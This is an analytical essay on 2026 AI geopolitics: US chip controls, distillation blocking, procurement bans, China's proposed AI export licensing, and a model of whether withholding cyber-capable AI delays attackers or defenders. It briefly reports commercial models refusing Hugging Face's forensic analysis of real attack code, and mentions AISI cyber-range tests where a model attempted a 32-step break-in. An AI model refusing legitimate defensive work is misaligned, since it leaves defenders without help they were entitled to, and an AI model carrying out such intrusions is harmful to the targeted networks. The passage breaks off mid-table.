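Nvidia gave no reason, but Beijing had been restricting imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company's American licence covered up to about 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. In November, Reuters reported that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

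If that number is right, China was leaving idle more than seven times the computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre. But the number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 gives $4,000 per chip, far below any plausible price for an H200, so either Nvidia booked most of those sales in another period or the number is too high. Either way, China's shortage of chips in late 2026 was partly Beijing's choice.

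The United States then restricted computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops.

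The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. A foreign data centre could therefore still rent out 512 chips, the number DeepSeek used for the last stage of R1's training, but not the 2,048 it used for V3. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a cluster between connected sites.

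The controls can slow China down and also push its developers towards cheap, efficient models, because a chip shortage can make models weaker while leading developers to find ways to run them at lower cost. Suppose controls leave a developer with 40 chips instead of 100, and the shortage leads it to find a way to get 1.5 times as much work from each. It can then do as much as 60 chips could without the improvement, so it trains weaker models than it would have with all 100. But each answer costs a third less, and its customers abroad get a cheaper model. To train models as good as it would have with 100 chips, the developer would have to get 2.5 times as much work from each of its 40.

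There is fairly good evidence that controls slow China. Moonshot is short of computing power and has warned of longer gaps between releases, although Chinese companies have a reason to exaggerate such problems. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes developers under pressure from both the new rule and American companies' moves against distillation.

It is harder to show that export controls made Chinese models efficient, because no one can observe what Chinese developers would have done without them. The Economist attributes the focus on efficiency partly to them, but Google published large mixture-of-experts models before the controls began, and China's domestic price war would have rewarded efficiency anyway. The controls probably sped up work on methods that developers everywhere wanted.

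China's main long-term response to US export controls is to make its own chips. Chinese chip designers are signing up domestic suppliers and developing key technologies themselves, though people in the industry expect the new controls to disrupt supply for a while, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*. Beijing's limits on the H200 subsidise these companies by guaranteeing them customers, and the burden falls on Chinese AI developers, who have to use worse chips.

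### Blocking distillation and threatening sanctions

American developers can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts, checking customers' identities and hiding the steps of a model's reasoning. Price does little to deter it. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would have cost $400,000 at Opus 5's rate of $25 per million output tokens, if each had produced 1,000 tokens. At ten times that length, they would have cost $4 million, about a fiftieth of the estimated cost of training a frontier open-weight model. Price cuts make distillation even cheaper, so protection depends almost entirely on controlling access.

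Controlling access also drives away ordinary customers. Liu describes a video creator in Chengdu who used Claude through a virtual private network and an intermediary, because Anthropic does not offer it in China. When Anthropic blocked the account, the creator switched to OpenAI's coding tool. A Chinese developer can use intermediaries or change suppliers in the same way, so a block by one company achieves little unless its rivals are equally strict. However, the reported delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 suggests that blocking has some effect.

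Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, drew a response from the American government. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that the White House accused Moonshot of using banned chips and that Nvidia's chief executive disputed the accusation. The Economist reported that some officials wanted to put Chinese developers on trade blacklists or warn American companies against using their models.

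In November, the Commerce Department added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its Entity List on a different basis. It cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips, but did not state in the rule that any diversion had taken place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Anyone selling these companies products covered by US export rules needs a licence, which will probably be refused. Most of the seven belong to or share a name with Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and one is Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex. Moonshot was not among them. Stanciuc's *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (2026) reports that Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and plans to fight the listing.

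Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would restrict what people may supply to it. The company would find it harder to get chips and software, but Airbnb or anyone else could keep running a published Chinese model. Treasury sanctions are more severe because they can forbid Americans to deal with a company at all. They would end Moonshot's hopes of a share of Microsoft's revenue, but people who have already downloaded K3 would still have their copies.

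China can also retaliate. In September 2025, the United States extended the Entity List's restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. American threats against a Chinese AI company are therefore less credible when American factories need something China can withhold.

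### Keeping Chinese models out of government

A procurement ban is meant to keep sensitive data and decisions away from a rival's technology. It also gives American developers some guaranteed customers. Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices in January 2025. The defence authorisation act of December 2025 required the Defense Department to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department. The House chairmen who investigated Airbnb and DoorDash want to go further and bar Chinese models from all federal contract work and from sensitive infrastructure.

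Such bans no longer add much to what agencies pay for simple tasks, because small American models such as Luna now cost about the same as DeepSeek's. A ban on an app is easy to check, but a ban on a model is harder to enforce because a contractor may not know that a coding tool runs on a modified Chinese model, as the case of Cursor showed. This problem grows each time the ban is extended, from agencies to contractors and then to their suppliers.

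After K3, American companies began to fear a limit on open models in general, which would be much broader than a ban on Chinese models in government. On 24 July, Nvidia and 24 other companies published a letter against "premature restrictions" on open weights. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) reports that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. A day later, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 signatories, including OpenAI.

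The letter argues that open models strengthen competition, reduce dependence on a single provider and let users keep control of their data. It accepts that nobody can recall a published model and that modified versions are hard to trace, but proposes to manage those risks without a ban. Chow (2026) writes in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* that limits could also drive more users to Chinese systems. On distillation, the letter asks for targeted legal action against unlawful copying rather than sweeping restrictions on a technique that most developers use. OpenAI signed the letter after accusing DeepSeek of distillation, which shows that a company can object to particular copying and still oppose a general rule against it.

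Many of the signatories, such as the chipmakers and cloud companies, have a commercial interest in open models, but that does not make their argument wrong. If the US government restricted all open models, American developers would have to stop publishing theirs, while a user in Indonesia could still download Chinese models such as Qwen. Restricting only Chinese models would let American developers keep publishing, but *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) points out that developers elsewhere would keep using the Chinese models, which would put American researchers at a disadvantage.

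China's developers would lose little from an American procurement ban, since few federal agencies were likely to be customers. A ban matters more if other governments copy it. Australia, for example, banned DeepSeek from federal government devices in February 2025.

### Selling and giving away American AI

The United States can also try to make its own AI more attractive abroad. An executive order of July 2025, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, created the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and feasibility studies. In October 2025, the Commerce Department began by asking companies how the programme should work.

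Cheap credit can significantly reduce the cost of a data centre. Suppose a country borrows $100 million for ten years. At 8% interest it pays $14.9 million a year, and at 4% it pays $12.3 million. The total saving is worth about $17 million today, equivalent to a 17% discount from the supplier. An American package with such a loan could then compete with a Huawei data centre financed by the Chinese state. Cheap credit would help much less against a free model that a ministry can run on servers it already has.

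The US government has the means to lend. In December 2025, Congress raised the limit on the total commitments of the International Development Finance Corporation, which finances projects in developing countries, from $60 billion to $205 billion. But that limit covers everything the corporation supports, including mines and ports, and none of it is reserved for AI.

Large sales have gone ahead without any such help. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. Authorisation does not mean that a data centre is running. Both buyers are also wealthy, so their purchases reveal little about whether the United States can win over countries that choose Chinese models for their low price. Help would have reached those countries if a ministry or local company were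 using an American system it could not otherwise have afforded, but a call for proposals or a higher lending limit does not show that this has happened.

American companies have released open models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Amazon's Ergo. Some have been downloaded widely, but American and all other non-Chinese companies together account for at most 13% of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter. These releases also help Chinese developers, who can study and distil an American open model without getting past account checks.

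China can respond with its own credit, training courses and WAICO's promises of infrastructure. It also benefits when American supply looks unreliable. When the US government cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 for three weeks in June, companies began testing open models that nobody could switch off, according to The Economist. American loans do little to reassure customers who expect another cutoff.

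### Effects on third countries

The responses have very different effects on countries that build neither frontier models nor advanced chips:

| Response | Effect on third countries | AI diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Price cuts | American models cost less, and Chinese suppliers have to compete with them | Faster |
| Chip controls on China | Chinese models improve more slowly, but their developers have more reason to let others host them | Mixed |
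| Chip licences for countries where diversion is a risk | Local data centres may have to wait for chips or go without | Slower |
| Blocking distillation | Free Chinese models arrive later, and American services check customers more strictly | Slower |
| US procurement bans | Little, unless other governments copy them | Little change |
| Financed export packages | Data centres become more affordable for governments that get a loan | Faster, once they are running |
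| Open American models | Users have a second source of free models | Faster |

Price cuts probably spread AI the most, because they reach every customer immediately and don't need any government's approval. Open American models reach fewer people but give a country more bargaining power with Chinese suppliers, because the health ministry in the earlier example could use one as its second working model.

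The November chip rule restricts third countries more than any other measure. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters or parents if exporters report the sales. If Microsoft and a Malaysian cloud company both want to build a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, only the Malaysian company's chips need a licence. Malaysian hospitals could still use AI, and perhaps just as soon, but they would be more likely to rent it from an American company.

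This may suit the United States, since the agency also said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the country wants the world to adopt American technology. A government that wanted its own data centres might instead turn to Huawei, whose chips are worse and scarce but do not require Washington's permission. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and tighter limits on chips, so Malaysia could be penalised for what Chinese companies do in its data centres.

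The licensing rules do less to stop the spread of Chinese open-weight models. Whether remote access needs a licence depends on who receives the computing, and when a Brazilian host runs Qwen for Brazilian customers, the recipients are those customers, not Alibaba. The host may need a licence for new chips because it is in Brazil, but it would need the same licence to run gpt-oss. The chip licence therefore slows both Chinese and American open models in Brazil, and gives an advantage to whichever model runs best on the chips the host already has.

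## When governments stop sharing their best models

Governments can restrict exports of AI models as well as chips. In June 2026, the United States cut foreigners off from two leading American models for 18 days, and in October China proposed to require licences for some exports of its most advanced AI. The American order covered use over the internet, which the Chinese proposal would not restrict.

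### What a government gains and loses by withholding

A country that shares its best models earns revenue from foreign customers, and its government gains some influence over the states that use them. Sharing may also spread the country's technical standards. Cheung and Wang quote Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor who calls this "using technology to carry rules" and expects countries that adopt open Chinese models to "naturally accept" the standards that come with them.

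Withholding a model can protect a country's lead, because rivals can't distil it without access. It can also keep the model away from some of the people who would misuse it, and it lets the government offer access in return for a concession. But these benefits shrink once foreigners can get a substitute elsewhere. Kotasthane and colleagues call the wait for a substitute the "compensation delay" in a paper published by the Takshashila Institution in India.

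Suppose sharing a model is worth 4 units a month to a government. Withholding it is worth 10 a month until foreigners find a substitute, and nothing after that. Sharing for a year is worth 48, so withholding for the whole year is worth more only if the substitute takes longer than 4.8 months to arrive.

The government could also lift the restriction when the substitute arrives. If all the foreign customers came back, it would earn 10D + 4(12 − D), which is always more than 48. If only half came back, it would earn 10D + 2(12 − D), which is more than 48 only if the substitute takes more than three months to arrive. With a delay of four months, the average lag Epoch AI gives for open-weight models in 2026, withholding earns more than 48 in this example if more than a quarter of the customers return.

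A government can order a company to cut off hosted access to a model and restore it later, but once the company has published the model's weights, the government can withhold only the next model.

### Two American attempts

The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, days before leaving office. The rule capped the number of AI chips that most countries could import. It also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An American company would have needed a licence to copy such a model to many foreign data centres, but foreigners could still have used the model over the internet.

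The rule did not control published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, on the reasoning that restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. A Chinese developer could therefore have ended the controls on an American model by publishing the weights of a stronger one.

The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Cheung and Wang wrote in August 2026 that nothing had replaced the controls on weights.

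The department had already tried a much blunter measure on 12 June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic shut both down for all users, including Americans. An order based on nationality is hard to apply to an online service because a company seldom knows its customers' citizenship, though it may know where they are and how they pay. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

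Chinese trade officials followed the episode. The Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre's *Weekly Report on Trade Measures and Legal Services* (2026) listed the ban on 22 June among the week's main trade measures and listed its withdrawal two weeks later.

An 18-day cutoff loses few sales while it lasts, but the government may lose more afterwards if customers stop trusting it. With the numbers above, withholding for 18 days would bring the government 6 instead of 2.4 from sharing, a gain of 3.6. If the scare then led a tenth of foreign customers to leave for good, the government would lose 0.4 a month, which would cancel the gain after nine months. Nobody has published an estimate of how many customers left, but The Economist reported that companies began testing open models, which suggests that at least some prepared to leave.

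### Did a Chinese model fill the gap?

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the American order. A company can't train such a model in a day, so the order can't have been why Z.ai made it. At most, it might have affected the release date.

The timing could easily be a coincidence. Suppose China's dozens of active developers together publish one notable open model a week, at random times. An 18-day ban on American models would then have a 92% chance of overlapping with at least one release, and the chance of a release on any given day would be 13%.

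The release of GLM-5.2 shows that Washington could not leave foreigners without a capable new model, because a rival had one ready. But GLM-5.2 was weaker than the models it might have replaced. In later British and American hacking tests, it did worse than Kimi K3, which was well behind the best American models. In terms of the first pricing game, GLM-5.2 could serve customers who could use either model, while those who needed the best one had to wait or turn to another American company.

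The tripling of Chinese models' use on OpenRouter between May and June doesn't show whether the ban drove customers to China either. Cheaper agents or a popular release in early June could also have caused it, and a monthly total doesn't separate the days before the ban from those after it. A better test would be whether companies that used Fable 5 moved to GLM-5.2 after 12 June and stayed with it after 30 June. Traffic from later in the summer is less useful, because Kimi K3 came out in mid-July and OpenAI cut its prices two weeks after that.

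### China's debate in the summer of 2026

Chinese scholars were discussing limits on open weights well before the government proposed any. In May, at a meeting organised by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of rules. Developers would register basic open-source technology with the authorities. They would need a security assessment and export approval for frontier technology, and in principle they would not publish technology vital to national security.

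Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed a list of models that nobody may publish, such as those whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons. Cheung and Wang describe both proposals.

In early July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as offences under the National Security Law. Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that the talks covered sending training data abroad and whether foreigners should still be allowed to download the weights of Chinese models.

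Between these two reports, President Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, attending in person for the first time. He called on countries to encourage open source and sharing, and promised 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries. He made this general commitment to openness while a ministry was asking companies whether one important kind of openness should continue.

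The October proposal treats open models leniently, but this doesn't show that Xi's speech protected them from the ministry, since the leniency could have been planned from the start. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, says in *What Is China's "AI Ban" About?* that drafting began in the first half of the year. Two lawyers who took part told the account that the technical limits had changed over several months to keep up with the industry, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns.

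### What the October proposal covers

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. China would ban exports of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. The public could comment until 15 November.

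Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, sets out the limits for AI. The core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- Training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The first limit, 10²⁶ operations, is high for a country short of chips. Huawei's whole Horinger data centre, running at 40% of its theoretical speed, would take about five weeks to reach it. The second limit covers large models that need relatively little computing to train because they use few of their parameters at a time. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 16 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, would have to be trained on about a thousand trillion tokens to reach the first limit. Adding more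 experts could take such a model past 2 trillion parameters in total without much change to the computing needed per token.

Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong counts it among the top ten. The ranking condition could cover more or fewer models depending on which ranking the ministries use. K3, for example, came near the top of Arena's table but did much worse at hacking.

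The proposal would also restrict models by their training data and purpose. China would ban exports of any model trained on what it classes as core national data, however small the model, and require a licence for one trained on "important" data, a less sensitive class. Advanced agents, such as those that can break a job into 20 or more steps with a given accuracy, would also need a licence. China would ban exports of high-performing agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or sensitive government work.

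The treatment of a restricted model depends on how it reaches foreigners. The Commerce Ministry explained this in an interview, CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Export Catalogue* (2026):

| How foreigners get a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an app, website or programming interface | No licence |
| As a light version that runs on the user's own device | No licence |
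| By downloading weights that are already public | No licence |
| By downloading weights that a developer publishes in future | Licence, granted automatically |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| On a foreign customer's servers, from unpublished weights | Licence, on application |

Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) also reports the automatic licences for future open releases. The ministry promises almost immediate approval.

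The proposal would, a little oddly, make it harder for a developer to sell a model's weights privately than to release them for free. Suppose a bank in Jakarta wants to run ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu has kept closed, on its own servers. Baidu would have to apply for a licence and wait. If Baidu published the weights for everyone, the licence would be automatic and the bank could download them.

Even with automatic approval, a licence requirement would give the Chinese government more control over frontier models. Before October, a Chinese developer could publish one without an export licence. Under the proposal it would need a licence, and the government could later stop granting licences automatically for certain models. It could then hold back new releases, which matter more to dependent customers than the old ones.

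### Registration has already begun

Since 16 October, Chinese companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including exports they had already begun. They must register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under a foreign owner's control. The ministry can add other cases. Companies must state on the form who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price.

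According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week and then completed open releases and licensing abroad. They probably had to register because an open licence lets foreigners use a technology. People abroad were already using DeepSeek's models before this, as ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out.

A state-affiliated account has reason to make the process look easy, but other companies' releases also suggest that the process has not blocked publication. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights became public in October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November.

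The limits were still proposals when the comment period closed on 15 November. The announcement set no date for the final catalogue, and registration continues until that catalogue takes effect.

### Does a laggard close as it catches up?

In the open-release game, a follower may stop publishing when the race becomes tight. A government could do the same. While its companies are behind, releasing their models for free wins users and teaches foreigners little. Once its companies catch up, the government has a lead to protect, or at least a model worth bargaining with.

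China's proposal fits this prediction in one respect. It singles out models in the world's top ten, so a model would be controlled because it had caught up. That month, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only three points behind the best American model on Artificial Analysis's index.

The timing fits less well, because the ministries began drafting in the first half of 2026, before Kimi K3 persuaded many people that the gap had nearly closed. Moonshot also published K3.1 Pro three weeks after registration began, although a government worried about its lead should have kept that sort of model inside the country. So far, Beijing has asked for more information about its best models but has not stopped developers from giving them away.

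Solar power is a useful comparison because China is far ahead in it. Kotasthane and colleagues point out that China never restricted exports of solar panels, even when it dominated the market, because its manufacturers depended on selling them everywhere. Announcement No. 48 would not restrict panels either, but it would control 12 technologies for making them, along with key equipment. The ministry's answers mention no automatic licences for solar technology like those for open-source AI.

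China would thus guard its know-how more closely in solar, where it leads, than in AI, where it trails, as the prediction implies. The comparison is imperfect because a solar production line is physical and can't be published online like model weights, and because the ministry says it is worried about military and space uses. Still, China's plan for closed AI models resembles its approach to solar, where it sells the panels but controls the technology for making them. Foreigners could freely buy the models' outputs, but the weights would require a licence.

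If Beijing refused or delayed a licence for an open release, that would be a clearer test. If it did so soon after a Chinese model took the lead, and returned to automatic approval when that model fell behind, proximity to the frontier would be a convincing explanation. If Beijing instead tightened controls generally, and continued to do so while Chinese models fell further behind, there would have to be another explanation.

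### A forecast of restrictions from late 2028

In August 2026, Kotasthane and colleagues proposed three thresholds that China would have to cross, roughly in order, before restricting its best models made sense. They expected gradual restrictions to begin around late 2028.

The first threshold is consolidation among Chinese AI developers. Their number has to fall to perhaps five to eight large companies, because Beijing can coordinate five companies but not several hundred. Kotasthane and colleagues thought this consolidation was under way.

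Consolidation could also give the remaining companies a reason to welcome a restriction on publishing their models. Suppose two companies each earn 50 abroad if both keep their models closed. If only one publishes, it becomes better known and earns 60, while the other earns 10, and if both publish, each earns 20. Each company does better by publishing, whatever the other does, so both publish and earn 20. A government that forbade both to publish would raise their earnings to 50 each, just as an export tax in the trade model stops a country's companies from undercutting one another. Such a rule would be much harder to enforce with hundreds of developers.

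The second threshold is lock-in. If China restricted its models while customers could easily leave, they would switch to other open models, and Alibaba would lose cloud business. Once customers have built their systems around Chinese clouds, Alibaba could move them from free downloads to paid access. Lock-in was at an early stage in August, and DoorDash's estimate that it could stop using most of its Chinese models almost immediately suggests that this hasn't changed.

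The third is that developers elsewhere publish models good enough to keep American prices down, so further Chinese releases would no longer add much pressure. Kotasthane and colleagues thought that China had not reached this point either.

If American and European open models are good enough to replace Chinese ones, China gives up little by restricting its own, but foreigners also have a substitute ready. Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that a restriction would give China real bargaining power if others needed 12 to 18 months to catch up, and very little if they needed only a few months. The conditions that limit China's losses from a restriction could therefore also make it useless for bargaining.

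The October proposal appeared ten weeks after the forecast was published and about two years earlier than the forecast predicted. None of the three thresholds had clearly been crossed. But the forecast describes four kinds of restriction and the proposal contains only parts of two, so it would be unfair to call the forecast simply wrong. Under the proposal, companies need a licence to install unpublished models abroad if the models exceed a capability limit. It also promises easier terms for members of WAICO, Xi's international AI organisation, when they cooperate on training and share technology. It does not make developers wait six months before publishing weights, or reserve a model's most useful abilities for paying customers.

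What the thresholds got wrong, I think, is the amount of coordination that a mild restriction needs.

A ministry may be unable to persuade hundreds of developers to act together, but a limit of 2 trillion parameters affects only the few that build models of that size. A restriction that leaves hosted access and open releases alone also doesn't depend on customers being locked in, because it gives them no reason to leave. The thresholds may still matter for a restriction that would make Chinese companies lose foreign business, which Beijing has not yet tried.

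### Other reasons to restrict

Governments can restrict models for reasons that have little to do with catching up, and each reason would lead them to start somewhere different:

| Reason | What a government would restrict first | Fit with the October proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a lead | All new weights of the best models | Weak, since open releases get automatic licences |
| Preventing misuse | Dangerous abilities, however foreigners get them | Partial |
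| Bargaining power | Hosted access and new releases, country by country | Weak, apart from easier terms for WAICO members |
| Keeping companies and know-how | Foreign takeovers and sales of technology | Strong |
| Copying American rules | Closed weights above a computing limit | Strong |

The ministry gives security as its reason. It proposes to ban exports of AI that writes and alters malicious code, which it says terrorists or other hostile groups could use to attack infrastructure. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the ministry's stated aim of "ensuring that AI remains under human control". The rules on cyber tools and sensitive data support this explanation, because they apply to small models as well as leading ones.

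Automatic licences for open releases do not support the idea that Beijing withholds models to prevent harm. Someone planning an attack can download a published model and remove its safeguards, whereas a foreign bank that licenses a closed one is a known customer. A senior engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang a possible justification for treating open releases more leniently: few people have the computers to run the largest models at a dangerous scale, and the United States, which does, already has better models. That argument gets weaker as computing becomes cheaper. Whether withholding a model would prevent much harm is a separate question from whether Beijing believes it would.

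The wish to keep companies in China explains more of the text. Manus, a startup that became famous for its AI agent in spring 2025, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December, Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks, and the government prohibited the purchase in April 2026. In August, Manus said it would stay independent.

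Rong argues that this case helped turn a one-off intervention into standing rules. The registration requirement covers transfers of Chinese technology to foreign owners, which is almost exactly what happened with Manus. The proposed limits on agents might also apply to a similar product before its developer moved abroad. China would have reason to adopt such rules even if it were far from the frontier, since a government can lose a promising company to a foreign buyer at any stage of a race.

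China may also have imitated the United States. The limit of 10²⁶ operations and the exemption for published weights both appeared in the American AI Diffusion Rule, and the Chinese ministry says it consulted international practice. Yuyuan Tantian argues that the approaches differ because the American rule treated countries differently while China's limits are technical, but giving WAICO members better terms also treats countries differently. China added a parameter limit and a ranking of its own, so it did not simply copy the American text.

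A proposal can also be useful in negotiations before it becomes law. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the controls as part of China's competition with Washington, although the ministry says they are not aimed at any country. Chan notes that the two governments were then making progress in talks on AI safety and on a system for notifying each other of dangerous incidents. But closed Chinese models give Beijing much less leverage than rare earths did in 2025, because American companies mostly use China's open models and can keep the copies they already have.

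## What cheap release does to security and to efforts to slow down

A government that withholds a dangerous model to keep it from attackers also keeps it from the people who defend hospitals and power grids. A rival's cheap or free models reach both attackers and defenders. They also complicate any plan to slow AI down, because the rival may catch up while the leader pauses.

### Who waits longer

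Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models what happens when a developer withholds an AI system that is useful for both attack and defence, such as one that finds flaws in software. Other groups then look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through an intermediary or download a foreign model. Each group finds a substitute at a random time, at a constant rate λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years and its chance of still having nothing after t years is e^(−λt).

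Commey assumes a rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and 0.70 for defenders, so these attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. The rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

If the developer publishes the model immediately, attackers and defenders both have it from the start. If the developer withholds it, sophisticated attackers still have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year. At the one-year mark, publication has therefore raised the capability these attackers can expect to have by 39% of the full amount, compared with 50% for defenders. So withholding the model holds back defenders more than the attackers it is aimed at.

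The result depends on whether attackers or defenders are quicker. In another of Commey's examples, attackers have a rate of 0.2 and defenders 1.5, perhaps because the defenders are large companies that can buy the best models. Publication then adds 0.82 for attackers and 0.22 for defenders.

A rival that gives its models away offers everyone another route to a substitute, and in this calculation the rates of separate routes add up. If the rival's releases add 1 a year to both original rates, the average wait falls to 0.51 years for attackers and 0.59 for defenders. If the leader publishes too, the probability of having access after a year rises by only 0.14 for attackers and 0.18 for defenders, so withholding achieves much less than before.

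Commey assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, but a free download is available to everyone on the same day. If a rival published a good enough model after exactly six months, the average wait would fall from 12.6 months to 4.8 for attackers and from 17.1 to 5.1 for defenders, which would almost eliminate the defenders' disadvantage. This assumes that defenders can run the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, so a small hospital would have to rent access from a hosting company.

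### Unskilled attackers and permanent copies

Publication gives nearly the full capability to unskilled attackers, who can't steal weights or distil a model and would otherwise get almost none of it. Faster access for defenders is therefore not enough to show whether publication is a good idea.

Suppose one unit of capability does as much harm in a sophisticated attacker's hands as it prevents in a defender's. With the original rates, publication does 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11 more good than harm after a year, before counting unskilled attackers. They gain a whole unit, so publication does more harm than good overall if they do even an eighth as much harm with it as sophisticated attackers would.

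A rival that releases free models does not change this balance. If its releases add 1 a year to the rate of every group, including the unskilled, the leader's own publication adds only 37% as much as before for all three groups, so its harm and benefit fall in the same proportion. The leader therefore has no new reason to publish, but its choice matters less because unskilled attackers can get their model from the rival.

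Publication is also permanent. A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix weak safeguards or withdraw the model. It loses these options when it publishes the weights, because people can copy them and run the model privately. Commey includes a separate cost for this loss. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still helps a little, because experts know how to remove the refusals but casual users may not.

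Commey also uses a computer model to compare four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate publication with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by publication in 31%, controlled access in 18%, and immediate publication with almost no safeguards in 7%. The share for controlled access ranged from 8% to 32% depending on how widely the assumptions could vary. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not the odds that a policy is right.

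Restrictions on commercial AI models hindered defenders after a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI traced the intrusion mainly to an internal research model it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial models blocked requests that contained real attack code. The team instead used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which also kept the evidence private.

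The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes the disagreement that followed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The incident partly supports Delangue, since it suggests that a capable defender may need a model nobody can switch off. But Hugging Face is an AI company, and few hospitals could have done the same.

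### How far open models trail in hacking

Withholding a model delays the spread of its capabilities only until someone publishes another that is good enough, so the delay depends on how far published models lag behind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this lag as the number of months between the releases of comparable models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put it at four to seven months. Internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

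The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. They ranged from tasks that need little security training to eight that need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a set of simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model must carry out a whole attack. The best known, The Last Ones, is the 32-step break-in that Kimi K3 later attempted, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

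| Test | Open model | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
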